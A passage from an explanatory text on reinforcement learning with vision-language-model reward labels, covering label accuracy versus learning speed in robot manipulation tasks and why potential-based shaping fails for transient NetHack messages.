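| Press button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Better |
| Open window | 55% | Better | Better |
| Open door | 49% | Worse | Slightly better |
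| Open drawer | 48% | Worse | Slightly better |

Accuracy alone doesn't predict where the direct reward fails, since the reward interfered at 70% accuracy and helped at 55%. Which mistakes the annotator makes probably matters more than how many, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times on the door task. Agents learned clearly faster when accuracy was 60% or higher. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse early in training than those given only the task's reward. Yet even with every label wrong, they eventually learned the task and outperformed those agents. This shows striking robustness to wrong labels, but it also suggests that part of the benefit comes from extra exploration rather than the labels' content.

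Potential-based shaping wouldn't transfer easily to Motif or ONI, because a NetHack message disappears at the next step, whereas an open drawer stays open and keeps its potential. If "The door opens." has a potential of 1.2 and the blank screen after it has 0, the agent gains 0.99 × 1.2 and then loses 1.2 one step later. The two cancel after discounting. The potential would have to depend on something lasting, such as the state of the level. Shaping also needs a task reward, because without one every policy earns the same total.

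Shaping would not have prevented the hallucinated oracle either. It preserves whatever policy is best under the task's own reward, including eating the mold if the faulty check makes that the best policy.
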